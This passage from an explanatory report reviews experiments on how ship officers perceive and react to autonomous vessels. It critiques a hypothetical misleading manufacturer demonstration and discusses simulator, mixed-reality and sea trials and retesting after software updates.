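| Hodne and Skåden | 7 officers and 2 VTS operators | A ship that answered questions on a web page | A bridge, a radar and a ship to steer |
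| Baldauf and colleagues | 14 VTS operators | A remotely controlled ship | Watchkeepers on another ship |

The experiment by Conceição and colleagues comes closest to an encounter at sea. Only the other ship's label changed between versions of each case, so any difference in behaviour came from the participants' expectations. The researchers recorded three of the quantities a test needs: the closest point of approach (CPA), the change of heading and the time before the participant acted. Participants in the simulator game kept farther from unmanned and unidentified ships and tended to take longer before passing them. These differences were larger among people with less training.

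The researchers also combined questionnaire answers into an index of confidence in autonomous ships, which averaged 3.2 out of 5. They split the participants into a more confident and a less confident half, and found no significant difference in how the two halves avoided the other ship. The result was the same in Madsen's experiment, which studied the other side of the encounter: what people said about the system did not predict what they did.

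Two features of the design limit the findings. The researchers explained the rule before each case, which removed any doubt about who should give way, and that doubt is a large part of the problem at sea. The online version also used still images, so participants had to imagine the effect of a turn. The researchers added the game partly to let people see the CPA change as they steered. The thesis *Study of interaction between conventional vessels and autonomous vessels* describes a similar questionnaire and a game written in MATLAB. It probably reports the same project, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

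Baldvinsson used a better setting, a realistic simulator, and a richer set of measures. The simulator logged the navigators' manoeuvres, and eye trackers recorded where they looked. The navigators also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers factors such as effort, time pressure and frustration. The time they spent looking at the controls and instruments correlated with how long they manoeuvred and how close they came to the other ship. One navigator used the VHF radio, and the outcome of that conversation seemed to affect how predictable the other ship appeared. With so few participants, these findings need testing in a larger study, for which this combination of measures is a good model.

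None of these experiments had watchkeepers on a moving bridge predict what an autonomous ship would do next and compared their predictions with the ship's track. The Gothenburg study did this with crewed ships, using equipment that simulator centres already have. Repeating it with software controlling one of the three ships would provide the missing test.

### A test that would mislead

Suppose a manufacturer invites 12 officers to a simulator to show that its ship is easy to understand. An instructor points out the autonomous ship on the radar and explains that it follows the COLREGs. The officers watch it give way in three crossings on a clear, calm day. In a questionnaire afterwards, 11 of the 12 agree that they understood what the ship was doing. The manufacturer reports that 92 per cent of navigators understand its ship.

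This is weak even as a survey, because with 11 positive answers out of 12, the true share among officers in general could be as low as 62 per cent. The design has larger faults.

The officers knew which ship was autonomous, so they watched it more closely than they would on a normal watch, when it would be one of a dozen radar echoes. The label may also have changed how they behaved, as it seems to have done in the Portuguese experiment. The wording of a label matters too. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* called its software a "maritime assistant" to avoid confusion and a possible negative reaction. That was reasonable for a survey of attitudes, but a test of understanding should not make participants feel better about the system than they would at sea.

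The officers also gave opinions instead of predicting what the ship would do. Opinions can be useful. The 1,009 captains and mates who described their doubts about automation gave designers a list of situations to test, and according to Norwegian SciTech News, letting seafarers try the systems might ease some of their concerns. But an officer who feels reassured after a demonstration may still expect the wrong turn. It would have been easy to ask the same 12 officers to write down the ship's next move three minutes before it made one.

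In clear weather, the officers could check the ship's movements by eye, and both sides applied the same rules. The manufacturer did not test in fog, where the two sides might apply different rules, or in swell, which can hide a small turn. Many of the published studies have the same fault, including the experiments on route exchange and contrastive explanations.

Finally, the ship gave way every time, so the demonstration could not show whether the officers would trust it too much and expect a manoeuvre that didn't happen. By the third run, they could safely answer "it will turn to starboard". The manufacturer would have learned more from a single run in which the ship failed to detect the officers' vessel than from the other three.

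### From the simulator to the sea

A full bridge simulator can stage failures and near misses safely, but its radar and AIS data are usually cleaner than real data, and its ships respond exactly as the program calculates. Testers should check some simulator results at sea before relying on them.

An intermediate step is to combine simulation with real ships. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* proposes testing collision avoidance systems by exchanging data between a simulation and a physical vessel, so that the real ship can avoid simulated ones. The same technique could let a watchkeeper on the bridge of another vessel, in real swell, see a simulated autonomous ship on the radar and chart and decide how to respond without any risk of hitting it. The simulated ship would not be visible through the window, so the method would suit night or fog scenarios at long range but could not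 test lights or hull signs.

A sea trial with a real autonomous ship needs wide passing distances, a safety officer who can stop either vessel, and no staged failures. It will also be small, but it can still expose a large error in the simulator results. Suppose watchkeepers correctly predicted what the ship would do 85 per cent of the time in the simulator. If that rate held at sea, a trial of ten encounters, each with a different watchkeeper, would produce five or fewer correct predictions only about once in 100 trials, so a result that low would give the testers reason to doubt the simulator results.

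A pass applies only to the software version and settings tested. Vasanthan and colleagues expect manufacturers to update autonomous navigation systems throughout the systems' lives. The effects of an update on complex software are hard to predict, and the European rules on marine equipment do not explicitly require new software tests after a change. Under IMO's Code, owners should re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes how it works and within what limits, whenever the software changes. The Code does not call for checking whether other crews still understand the ship.

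Repeating the whole test after every software update would be too expensive. The manufacturer could replay the original encounters with the new software and compare the tracks. If the ship still turns at the same time and by the same angle, to within, say, one minute and 5 degrees, the earlier results still apply. If it now turns later, turns less or turns twice, the manufacturer should test that encounter with watchkeepers again before the update is used at sea.
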